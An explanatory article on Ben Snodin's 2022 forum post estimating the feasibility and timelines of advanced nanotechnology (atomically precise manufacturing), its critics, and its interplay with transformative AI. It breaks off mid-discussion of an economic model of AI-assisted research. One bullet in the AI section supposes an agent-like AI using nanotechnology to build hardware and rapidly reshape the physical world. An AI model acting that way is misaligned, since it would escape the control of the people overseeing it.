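# Ben Snodin on advanced nanotechnology: feasibility, timelines, risk and the role of AI

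## Who is Ben Snodin, and what technology is he writing about?

Ben Snodin is a researcher who has studied the possible effects of advanced nanotechnology, his term for a family of technologies that would use molecule-sized machinery to make everyday objects. Nobody has built it yet. In May 2022 he set out his views in a long forum post, *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) He guessed that the technology had a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first, and he thought it could either raise or lower existential risk. He wanted two or three people to study how to make its arrival go well, and thought speeding it up was probably a bad idea.

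Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Snodin took this definition of TAI from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The definition depends on the size of the AI's effects, not on how it works, so AI can be very powerful and speed up research a good deal without counting as transformative.

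### The author and the post

Snodin studied physics at Oxford and stayed for a PhD in DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material for tiny structures. He worked on computer simulations of DNA origami, a technique in which short "staple" strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape. *Lattice models and Monte Carlo methods for simulating DNA origami self-assembly* (2018) reports that Snodin and colleagues simulated the complete assembly of a small origami using oxDNA, a simplified model of DNA. In *Coarse-grained modelling of the structural properties of DNA origami* (2018), he and his co-authors compared the model's shapes with images of real origami. He drew on this background in the 2022 post, listing intuitions from molecular simulation among his reasons for guessing that advanced nanotechnology might be possible.

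He also spent five years in finance as a quantitative analyst. He then became a Senior Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects, where he did much of the work for the post. He finished it at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, which he joined in early 2022. He says he put about nine months of full-time work into the post, spread over 20 months, and he marked many of its definitions and numbers as tentative. Later in 2022, he and Marie Davidsen Buhl compiled a database of more than 40 articles for newcomers to the subject, which he announced in *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*.

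Since then he has worked on AI. He was a project manager at the UK AI Security Institute, then a contractor for METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He now leads model evaluations at SaferAI and writes as Benedict Bruckamp, though his work on nanotechnology first appeared under the name Snodin.

### Drexler's idea

The post is mainly about atomically precise manufacturing (APM), an idea of the American engineer Eric Drexler. He developed it as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the late 1970s and made it famous in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, a book for general readers. He made the technical case later, in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

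Drexler proposes machinery that controls where molecules meet and react, whereas in ordinary chemistry they drift about in a liquid and react where they happen to meet. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he describes a "nanofactory" about the size of a desktop machine. It takes in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Mechanisms tens to hundreds of nanometres across carry these molecules into position. A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is 0.1–0.2 nm wide. Each reactive molecule bonds to a growing part at a chosen spot. Larger machines then join the small parts into bigger ones, and so on up to a product that a person can hold. A data file specifies the design, as in a 3D printer.

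Drexler (2013) explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that the atoms arrive packaged in molecules, the machinery guides the motion, and chemical reactions do the bonding. He rejects the popular picture of tiny fingers that pick up loose atoms, and he does not think that a nanofactory could make every possible object.

APM is very different from what people usually mean by nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) quotes the official US definition, which covers the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nm. Carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and the microscopes that image single atoms all fit this definition, but none of them is APM, because none lets people manufacture large objects according to a program. Snodin's doctoral research was nanotechnology in this everyday sense.

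The meaning of "nanotechnology" shifted as funding arrived. According to a 2013 University of Groningen article sympathetic to Drexler, his idea inspired a large US federal funding scheme, which lobby groups then took over to market "nano" creams and window cleaners. By 2022, Snodin's impression was that most researchers in the relevant fields had never heard of APM.

### Core, complex and consequential APM

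People who do talk about APM use the term loosely, so Snodin split it into three concepts, each more demanding than the last.

Core APM is any system of atomically precise nanoscale machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. "Atomically precise" means every atom is in its designed position. "Mechanically assembles" means the machines control the motion of each molecule until it forms a stable bond with the unfinished product.

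Core APM already exists in every living cell. The ribosome is a molecular machine that makes proteins by joining amino acids one after another, in the order set by a strand of messenger RNA. Both the ribosome and the protein it makes have exact atomic structures. Snodin cites an estimate from Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a ribosome can make its own mass in protein in roughly 5 to 12 minutes.

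Complex APM is an intricate system of very stiff machines that works in a vacuum, performs many operations per second and feeds progressively larger assembly systems. Its products range from the nanoscale to a metre and beyond. Snodin loosens two requirements here, so the machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise and the assembly only mostly mechanical. This is roughly the machinery Drexler has in mind.

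Consequential APM is complex APM that can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product within three days. Snodin distinguished it from complex APM because he was unsure that complex APM would lead to it. The machinery might work but be too unreliable, or too expensive to maintain, to make anything cheaply.

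The ribosome shows that core APM is feasible, but Snodin acknowledged that nature offers no such proof for complex or consequential APM. A ribosome is a flexible machine that works in water, where random thermal motion brings it building blocks, and it makes only chains of amino acids. Complex APM would have to build hard solids in a vacuum, with no liquid to carry the parts. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, is sympathetic enough to Drexler to have planned his own experiments, but he does not consider biology a good existence proof for such machinery because the materials and environment are too different.

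Drexler chose stiff structures partly because he could calculate how they would behave. In a rigid, heavily bonded solid, small errors in the modelled forces hardly change the result, whereas the shape of a protein depends on a delicate balance of energies. But Drexler concedes that stiff structures are among the hardest to synthesise. With present tools, researchers therefore can't hope to make the devices they can model with confidence, and this kind of APM has had the least laboratory work.

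Snodin's thresholds are much less demanding than Drexler's claims, which he gives as $1 per kilogram or less and three hours or less. Snodin allows a price 1,000 times higher and a time 24 times longer. (Drexler's figure for speed varies. *Nanosystems* opens with a limit of 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, and its worked design takes about one hour. In the 2015 conversation he thought that a nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.) Snodin chose these thresholds because he thought that meeting them would be more than enough to make the technology extremely important, and that they might cover more of the ways the next few decades could go.

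The lower bar on price is open to doubt. One reader replied under Snodin's post that at $1,000 per kilogram, a solar cell of typical thickness would cost about $5 per watt, far more than existing solar cells, and that batteries already cost less than $1,000 per kilogram. The reader concluded that the main question was how much better the products would perform. That seems right, because at this price the definition depends mostly on the words "very high performance", and Snodin put no number on them.

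### Why small machines might be fast and their products cheap

Snodin offered his reasons for expecting speed and low cost as intuitions rather than proofs. One is that a part moving at speed *v* over a distance *L* can make about *v/L* strokes per second, so it makes more strokes over a shorter distance at the same speed. In the 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler assumed molecules moving at 10 centimetres per second and spaced 1 nm apart, which gives 100 million reactions per second for each device. He then cut this to one million to allow for the rest of the system. Stiffness matters because heat makes everything at this scale jitter, and a floppy arm would miss a target the size of a small molecule.

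Small machines can also work side by side in enormous numbers. Snodin imagined an assembly system that fills a cube 1,000 nm on each side and performs one operation at a time. A trillion of these cubes fit in a cubic centimetre, with 10,000 along each edge. An atomic force microscope takes up at least a cubic centimetre and can move only one atom at a time with its fine tip.

Snodin cautioned that each operation contributes almost nothing to an object of ordinary size. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper on combining many small fabricators into one factory, a single fabricator placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. For this reason, Snodin expected such machinery to take minutes, hours or days to make its own mass, rather than a second.

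For a rough estimate, suppose that Snodin's trillion systems each work at Drexler's reduced rate of a million operations per second and add one atom per operation. Together they would place 10^18 atoms per second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so placing that many would take about 14 hours. A cubic centimetre of solid diamond weighs 3.5 grams, and a block of machinery that heavy would need about two days to make its own mass. That meets Snodin's limit of three days but misses Drexler's three hours. To reach Drexler's speed, the devices would have to be smaller and more tightly packed, or do more at each step. This estimate leaves out the space that transport, power and cooling would need.

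The main reason to expect low prices is that machinery that makes its own mass quickly could also make more machinery. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares such machinery to a potato, which contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins yet costs less than a dollar a pound, because a potato can make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. Once the machinery is cheap, most of the remaining cost is materials and energy. Freitas and Merkle put suitable raw materials at about $0.10–0.50 per kilogram. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* puts the electricity at about a dollar per kilogram, assuming that building a block of product takes about as much energy as burning the same mass of wood or coal releases. Snodin thought that the machinery might also refine its own raw materials, so that it could accept crude inputs and leave harmless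 waste.

He also drew on a rough comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano between human artefacts and their biological counterparts. Christiano estimated that the artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. This suggests plenty of room for improvement, but it does not show that stiff machines in a vacuum are the way to achieve it.

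Rintamaki agrees that machines this small can work at high frequencies, but he leaves open how high. The scaling laws behind Drexler's figures treat matter as a continuous material, and Rintamaki argues that such models break down at the nanoscale. He adds that later studies of nanoscale mechanical computers found more sources of friction than Drexler had allowed for. He also withholds judgement on the claim that a kilogram could be produced in about an hour, because nobody has come close to demonstrating the chain of ever-larger assembly machines this requires.

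### The wider category

Snodin's forecasts were about advanced nanotechnology, which he defined more broadly than APM. He meant any highly advanced technology, based on nanoscale machinery, that lets people finely image and control nanoscale processes and roughly matches or exceeds the manufacturing abilities of consequential APM. This definition leaves most of the engineering open, so the machines could be soft, only partly precise, or reliant on something other than mechanical positioning. Snodin reasoned that a technology with these abilities could raise the same strategic problems however it worked.

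Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there was about an 80% chance that it would not look like complex APM. He called APM far more concrete and better explored than the alternatives, so most of what he was forecasting had no worked-out design. He also admitted that he had not thought much about those alternatives.

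## Did he think it could be built, and how soon without transformative AI?

Snodin thought advanced nanotechnology might well be possible but was unlikely to arrive soon. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, he gave a 20–70% chance that it is feasible, and a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. He called these guesses unstable and his dates "very made up".

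### Whether it is possible at all

Snodin used "feasible in principle" to mean that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology, whether or not the project would pay. He considered core APM certainly feasible, because ribosomes exist. He gave complex APM, meaning stiff, fast machinery that works in a vacuum, a 50% chance of being feasible. He knew of no convincing argument against it, but he wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that it was impossible. For example, atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, so perhaps no arrangement of them makes the parts that such machinery needs.

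If complex APM is feasible, he thought there was a 10–50% chance that consequential APM is feasible too. Multiplying the two guesses gives his range for consequential APM:

50% × 10% = 5%, and 50% × 50% = 25%.

He kept the second guess low partly because he worried about reliability and upkeep. He also thought that perhaps no real design could exploit the speed that small, stiff machines have in theory.

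Advanced nanotechnology includes consequential APM, so it must be at least as likely to be feasible. Snodin thought it much more likely, because it also includes many other possible technologies, and he estimated 20–70%. He noted that this was about three times his figure for consequential APM, which felt reasonable to him. He gave no further argument for the ratio, although it matters a lot. At the midpoints of his ranges, 15% for consequential APM and 45% for advanced nanotechnology, consequential APM is infeasible in two-thirds of the cases where advanced nanotechnology is feasible. In those cases, the technology would have to take a form that nobody has designed.

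Snodin gave his reasons for these numbers in a footnote. Drexler had sketched a reasonable-looking route and end point, and the technology needs no new physics. Snodin also gave some weight to the fact that nobody had shown APM to be impossible, even though some people had presumably tried. On the other hand, complicated things rarely turn out as people expect, and few technologies break sharply with past trends.

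The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who argued with Drexler in print between 2001 and 2003. According to Rintamaki, Smalley objected that atoms would stick to any manipulator, and that the ten or so atoms needed to control a reaction would not fit in the space available. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a reaction needs only about three atoms in that space. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the argument.

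But the lack of a successful refutation is only weak evidence that APM is feasible if few scientists have a reason to write one. A commenter under Snodin's post argued that scientists often convince themselves that Drexler's design can't work and then drop the subject, because publishing the argument would do nothing for their own research and the debate had not helped Smalley's reputation. Snodin accepted this point about incentives but still counted the lack of a great rebuttal as some evidence. How much it counts depends on how likely someone would be to publish a refutation if APM were impossible.

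Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, did engage with the question at length. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a summary on his blog, he accepts that machines can work at the level of single molecules, since living cells contain many such machines. Snodin read Jones as thinking that something like complex APM is feasible but doubting that it would have the abilities of consequential APM. Jones's doubts concern Snodin's second step, where Snodin's own estimate went as low as 10%. Rintamaki disagrees with Jones and says that *Nanosystems* already answers his criticisms about positioning, chemistry and error correction.

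### When it might arrive

Snodin's median date for the arrival of advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, was about 2110. Without that assumption, there may be no median date. If the chance of feasibility is 45%, for example, the chance that the technology ever arrives is at most 45%, so there is no date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. The chance that it exists by 2110 would then be about 22%, half of 45%. If the chance of feasibility is 70%, Snodin's upper figure, there is an overall median, but it falls some time after 2110.

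Snodin said his 2110 date depended heavily on when he expected transformative AI, which could speed up all technology enormously, so it isn't a forecast of what people would achieve without it. For comparison, he cited the economist Robin Hanson, who guessed in 2013 that something roughly equivalent was 100 to 300 years away. The early end of Hanson's range is close to Snodin's median.

Snodin worded his 1–2% estimate in two ways that mean different things. In his summary, he gave it as the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 "in the absence of transformative AI", which reads as a conditional probability that assumes no TAI comes. Later he gave it as the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 and TAI does not precede it, which is a joint probability. He then added the 1–2% to a 3% chance of arrival after TAI, for a total of 4–5%, which makes sense only if the 1–2% is a joint probability.

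The gap between the conditional and joint probabilities was small on his own numbers. He used a 16% chance of TAI by 2040, which would turn a conditional 1–2% into a joint probability of roughly 0.8–1.7%. The gap is much larger for anyone who expects TAI soon. With an 80% chance of TAI by 2040, the same conditional estimate would give a joint probability of about 0.2–0.4%.

Daniel Eth, a former colleague of Snodin's at the Future of Humanity Institute who had also thought about APM, gave him a guess of 1% for roughly the same event. Eth expected this guess to change, though probably by no more than a factor of ten. Snodin called it a "somewhat independent" data point. Their agreement is weak support for Snodin's estimate, because they had worked together and Eth commented on drafts of the post.

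### Slow progress and little money

The most obvious reason to expect a long wait was slow progress so far. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in the previous 35 years. At that pace, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years. Progress would have to be about three and a half times as fast on average to finish by 2110, and more than 17 times as fast to finish by 2040. His 1–2% therefore depends on the possibility that something would greatly increase the pace.

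He saw some ways this could happen. Few people had tried to develop APM directly, so nobody knew how fast a large, focused effort would go. A research field might form within a decade, or a rich private backer might appear. Better AI might also speed up the work. But the first steps towards APM seemed to have few commercial uses, even if the later ones had many, so companies and academics had little reason to begin.

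Snodin guessed that work fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology received $10–100 million a year. He thought most of the money went to Zyvex, an American company, and to a project at Canadian Bank Note, a security printing firm. Both were following what he considered the less promising of two routes.

### The soft path and the hard path

The soft path starts with large molecules that chemists and biologists already know how to make, such as proteins and DNA. Researchers would build them into a structure that holds small molecules in position while they react. The first products would help build better machines, which would gradually become stiffer. This differs from most synthetic biology, in which researchers make small changes to the working machinery of a cell. Snodin thought the synthetic biology approach very difficult, because small changes have effects that are hard to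 predict and biological machines often stop working outside their usual conditions.

The hard path starts with a scanning probe microscope, which moves an extremely sharp tip across a surface. The tip can image single atoms, push them, pick them up and put them down. Researchers on this path try to build stiff structures directly, usually in a vacuum and often at very low temperatures.

Snodin preferred the soft path but admitted that he had little independent basis for this view, which he had taken mostly from people around him, who had perhaps taken it from Drexler. Years of work at Zyvex had produced little, but he considered this weak evidence because the budget had apparently been small. Rintamaki concentrates on the hard path because he expects mature APM to consist of stiff machines in a vacuum, though he allows that the soft path might help people get there.

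The first step of the soft path is perhaps to use a protein structure to position molecules for assembly. Nobody had done this when Snodin wrote, but he thought a recently funded project might soon position molecules with DNA instead.

### What happened in the laboratory

The hard path has a longer experimental record. In 1990 Don Eigler of IBM published an image of the company's initials spelled in 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. Those atoms only rested on the metal, but in 2003 a Japanese group used an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki ranks this among the most important results in the history of APM, because mechanical force alone drove the chemistry.

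Diamond would be a much better building material than silicon for Drexler's purposes because it is so stiff. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, set out to build with it. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, the group hoped to assemble complex structures, with many tools working in parallel, by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

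Most of the group's work was calculation. One study modelled a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool has to hold its load with a chemical bond, which must then break at the right moment. The calculations showed that the carbon pair would bond readily to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, it took less energy to pull the pair off than to leave it behind. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper by the group reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, a result the physicist found hard to believe.

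Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental group to join the project. Moriarty had begun as a critic of Drexler's proposals. His team started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurred images. On silicon, researchers can restore a misshapen tip with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface, but on diamond the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare. The team never got as far as placing carbon atoms, and without clear images it couldn't have checked whether an attempt had worked.

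Moriarty switched to silicon, where his team used a tip to flip a mechanical switch on the surface. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reported that he was still sceptical about making large objects of any material atom by atom. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Its failure on diamond is stronger evidence that the first step is difficult than that a finished nanofactory couldn't run, but it supports Snodin's view that progress had been very slow.

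In March 2024, Rintamaki set out five milestones on the hard path: driving a chemical reaction mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure this way, making a motor, making an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. Researchers had reached only the first. Papers from 2021 and 2023 explored ways to stack atoms vertically, but he thought neither approach was right. He planned to start his own experiments by repeating the Japanese result from 2003, which suggests that the field had moved little in two decades.

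### Would anyone see it coming?

Snodin expected plenty of warning. He thought it would typically be obvious for many years that people were working on advanced nanotechnology. The field might come to look like AI did in 2022, with well-known companies working alongside many academics. He thought a secret government project very unlikely, and expected informed people to notice even that, for example because the relevant scientists had suddenly stopped publishing. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 report similarly thought that, unless there was a secret project, a sudden advance was extremely unlikely to surprise someone watching the field closely.

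Snodin pointed out that if the technology arrives within 20 years, it will probably be because progress was surprisingly fast, so the cases in which early preparation matters most are also the ones with the least warning. He thought rapid success with scanning probes was perhaps the most likely way for the engineering to prove easier than it looked, even though he considered the hard path less promising overall.

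By the spring of 2024, two years after the post, these signs had not appeared on the hard path. No large industry had formed, and Rintamaki found only a few relevant experiments.

### The argument over 1–2%

Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a related start-up about 20 years earlier, was more optimistic than Snodin about the engineering. In a comment under the post, he guessed that people could probably achieve Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in less than ten years, with around a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. He didn't know what would create such an organisation. He thought a company would wait a long time for any profit, and its first machine would probably be hard to use. Customers would then use that machine to make better ones and become competitors. He was more worried that a new cold war might lead armies to pay for the work.

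A billion dollars over ten years is $100 million a year, the top of Snodin's range for existing spending. If both men were roughly right, the field lacked organisation and direction more than money. *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, a post on why Drexler's 1986 prediction of assemblers within 30 years failed, also blames the lack of a project as competent as the wartime Manhattan Project. A reader replied that Drexler had simply underestimated the basic science, arguing that designing a drug is already hard, and a drug only has to be a static block of the right shape.

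The strongest attack on Snodin's number came from the commenter who had questioned the silence of Drexler's critics. This commenter put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, at least 100 times lower than Snodin's estimate. No existing research programme led there, the commenter argued, and without an effort on the scale of Apollo, a small number of researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row. Even a huge project would have slim odds, because it would have to work out synthesis, assembly, power and control in under two decades. Asked for details, the commenter gave a list of technical doubts about *Nanosystems*:

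- **Friction.** Nested carbon nanotubes, among the best bearings known at this scale, seem to have friction orders of magnitude worse than Drexler's figures. The edges of the tubes matter a great deal, and their effect is hard to calculate.
- **Lost energy.** Even a perfect solid turns some of its motion into heat when it vibrates, because stretching and squeezing it disturbs the thermal vibrations of its atoms. The commenter thought that this effect sets a tighter limit on efficiency than Drexler had allowed, though not a crippling one. Cooling was already a weak point of the design.
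- **Collective motion.** Drexler mostly analysed parts one at a time. A stiff arm is little use if the object it is working on sways relative to it, and surfaces that slide past each other without bonding would carry away more energy.
- **Electrical effects at surfaces.** At this scale, bending or squeezing almost any material can produce strong electrical effects, which change how stiff it is. Sometimes the change would help, but it is hard to simulate or measure.

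Hogg, Moses and Allis have developed a way to estimate friction from the random jitter of a simulated bearing. They applied it to nested nanotubes and to another kind of bearing, a hypothetical joint that turns on single chemical bonds inside a diamond-like housing. Such simulations can compare designs, but they can't show that anyone knows how to make them.

The commenter also doubted how far simulation could replace experiments. The most accurate methods, which start from quantum mechanics, were accurate only to within a few per cent on easy properties and struggled to simulate more than picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A machine that performs a million operations per second takes a million picoseconds for each operation.

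A researcher with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy raised further practical problems in the discussion under *Drexler's nanotech forecast*. Even in an excellent vacuum, stray gas soon contaminates very reactive surfaces. A tip that reaches for one atom may pick up a cluster. Heat will sometimes push a ratchet meant to release atoms one at a time backwards. Another reader answered that using 20 times the typical thermal energy to drive each step would mean the ratchet almost never reverses.

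The chance of reversal at that energy is about 2 in a billion per step, by the usual rule for thermal accidents. At a million steps per second, each ratchet would slip about once every eight minutes, or about once every four months with 30 times the thermal energy. The fix works, but a factory with trillions of such parts would still need to detect and repair errors constantly. This calculation covers only the ratchet, and contamination would need a separate solution.

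Snodin didn't dispute the technical list, and he agreed that the world was not on track for advanced nanotechnology within 20 years. But he objected to the confidence behind a figure of 1 in 10,000. He argued that in some of the very fastest imaginable scenarios, an assumption that had seemed certain will turn out to be false. He added that perhaps nobody had really tried yet, and that the technology might prove easier than it looked. He also said that a convincing case for such a low figure would be valuable, and that he might support someone to make it.

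The commenter answered that such caution can go too far, because if we never assign probabilities below 1%, we end up giving much the same probability to a simple event and to a long chain of events that all have to happen. The commenter also rejected the claim that nobody had tried, and published an expanded version of the criticism in January 2023.

Some of the gap exists because they were forecasting different things. The commenter gave about a 1% chance that by 2040 there would be systems that make the kinds of things living cells already make, but are perhaps 100 times as productive. Snodin's definition requires a wide range of very high-performance products, which the commenter considered much harder.

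The rest depends largely on whether the necessary breakthroughs would come separately or together. If five steps are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, well below even the commenter's limit. But the steps would not be independent if one development made them all easier. In Snodin's main scenario for advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without TAI, that development was AI that greatly sped up the relevant science but was too weak to count as transformative. The commenter expected machine learning to help little, because the structures are so unlike anything in its training data.

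## How did he expect AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up?

Snodin thought that AI could bring advanced nanotechnology forward, and that nanotechnology could do the same for AI. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, he described four ways this might happen:

- AI that is too weak to count as transformative AI (TAI) helps people model molecules and do research faster.
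- TAI arrives and leads quickly to advanced nanotechnology.
- Nanotechnology arrives before TAI and provides cheaper, more powerful computers, so TAI comes sooner.
- An agent-like AI, meaning one that acts on its own to achieve goals, uses nanotechnology to make better hardware and rapidly change the physical world.

He guessed there was a 3% chance that TAI would arrive first and nanotechnology would follow by 2040, which made up most of his overall estimate of 4–5%. The 3% depends directly on when TAI arrives, and some forecasters now expect very powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2022.

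### Help from AI that is not yet transformative

Snodin's main example of AI already helping was protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from the order of its amino acids. This is useful on the soft path, where researchers need to know what shape a new protein will take. Snodin thought stronger AI might bring surprisingly fast progress towards APM even if it fell short of TAI. This was his main scenario for nanotechnology by 2040 without TAI.

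In *How much will pre-transformative AI speed up R&D?* (2021), he asked forum readers for the essential reading on how much such AI would speed up research in general over the coming decades, and listed two papers on AI and innovation that he had already looked at. He didn't quantify this speed-up in his 2022 post, so the 1–2% he gave for nanotechnology without TAI is a direct guess rather than a calculation based on faster research.

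Two weeks before asking that question, he had posted his AI forecasts, which took him about 40 hours. They help explain why he considered it possible that AI could be powerful but not transformative. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do a significant fraction of cognitive tasks as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the part of the forecast based on his own reasoning, he gave a 57% chance that AGI would *not* change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought it hard for any new technology to push economic growth above 20% a year for decades, and gave AGI about a 30% chance of doing so.

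One reader found the 57% very hard to believe and said that even 10% would be a stretch. The reader argued that factories could make AI workers in huge numbers, and that those workers could improve the robots and solar panels needed to make more. Snodin replied that the reader had a stronger kind of AI in mind, and that he would give a significantly higher chance of transformation for AI of that kind.

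His main scenario for nanotechnology without TAI needs AI that can speed up molecular science enormously without first transforming everything else. If the reader was right, such AI may exist only briefly or not at all. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours likewise argues that a process for automating science could bring APM much sooner but would itself be transformative. In that case, nanotechnology might still arrive early, but after TAI.

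### How he got 3%

To estimate the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 after TAI, Snodin multiplied three guesses:

16% × 50% × 40% = 3.2%

The 16% is the chance of TAI by 2040, and the 50% is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible. The 40% is the chance that, if both are true, the technology gets built between TAI's arrival and 2040. He rounded the result to 3% and added his 1–2% for nanotechnology arriving without TAI first, which gave 4–5%.

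The 16% was close to his forecast from the year before, when he put the probability of TAI by 2040 at 14% and then said he would probably raise his TAI figures a little. He invited readers to substitute their own probabilities that TAI will arrive and that it will lead to nanotechnology. The first row of this table is his, and the others change one or two of his inputs.

| TAI by 2040 | Feasible | Built between TAI and 2040 | Result |
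|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 16% | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 16% | 70% | 40% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 70% | 40% | 25% |

Someone who was nearly certain of TAI by 2040 but agreed with Snodin about everything else would therefore put the chance of nanotechnology at nearly one in five. Feasibility limits that chance, because no AI, however intelligent, can build something that physics rules out. At the bottom of Snodin's range for feasibility, the chance of nanotechnology couldn't exceed 20% even if TAI were certain to arrive tomorrow.

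But the inputs would not stay fixed. In his 2021 forecast, Snodin gave TAI a 5% chance by 2030 and 14% by 2040, so almost two-thirds of the 14% fell in the 2030s. If he had a similar pattern in mind a year later, his 40% mostly covers cases in which TAI has less than ten years to produce nanotechnology. If TAI arrived in 2028, it would have about twelve years. If the extra time raised the 40% to 60%, a 90% chance of TAI would give 27% instead of 18%.

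Earlier TAI also leaves fewer cases in which nanotechnology could arrive without it. If nanotechnology stays as likely as before in those cases, raising the chance of TAI by 2040 to 90% cuts Snodin's 1–2% to about 0.1–0.2%. This estimate excludes cases where nanotechnology comes first and TAI follows before 2040. Almost all the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 would then come from cases where TAI arrives first, and Snodin doubted that planning ahead would be much use in those cases.

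### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasts differ widely, and none covers exactly what Snodin meant by TAI. The closest comes from a survey of AI experts in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey used a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10. The total of 35% is about twice Snodin's figure for TAI, and using 35% in his calculation gives 7%. The match is rough because Snodin's definition also includes changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which some of the experts may have placed below level 9.

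The same experts expected AGI later. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

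These dates may be too late. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours (the median forecast) with 80% reliability. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one of them. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress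 about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

If AI of this kind counted as TAI, Snodin's calculation would give 7–13% from its arrival before 2028 alone. Later arrivals and the extra years would add to this. But he defined TAI by its effects, and AI could outperform every expert for some time before it changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

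A bigger difficulty for nanotechnology is that the survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, and Lifland and colleagues describe their stronger milestone as the automation of all white-collar work. People or machines would still have to prepare the samples, run the microscopes and test whether a design works. Whether Snodin's 40% is too high or too low depends largely on how much this physical work slows progress.

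### Is intelligence what the field lacks?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks and works out how far AI could speed up a field when it can do only some of them. The effect depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

Suppose AI does a share *s* of the tasks so well that they cost almost nothing, and the laboratory moves its whole budget to the rest. If progress is only as fast as the slowest task, Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1/(1 − *s*). If good work on some tasks can partly make up for slow work on others, the maximum is higher, and one moderate setting in his model gives 1/(1 − *s*)². With these two limits, perfect AI would speed up research two to four times if it did half the tasks, and 10 to 100 times if it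 did 90% of them.

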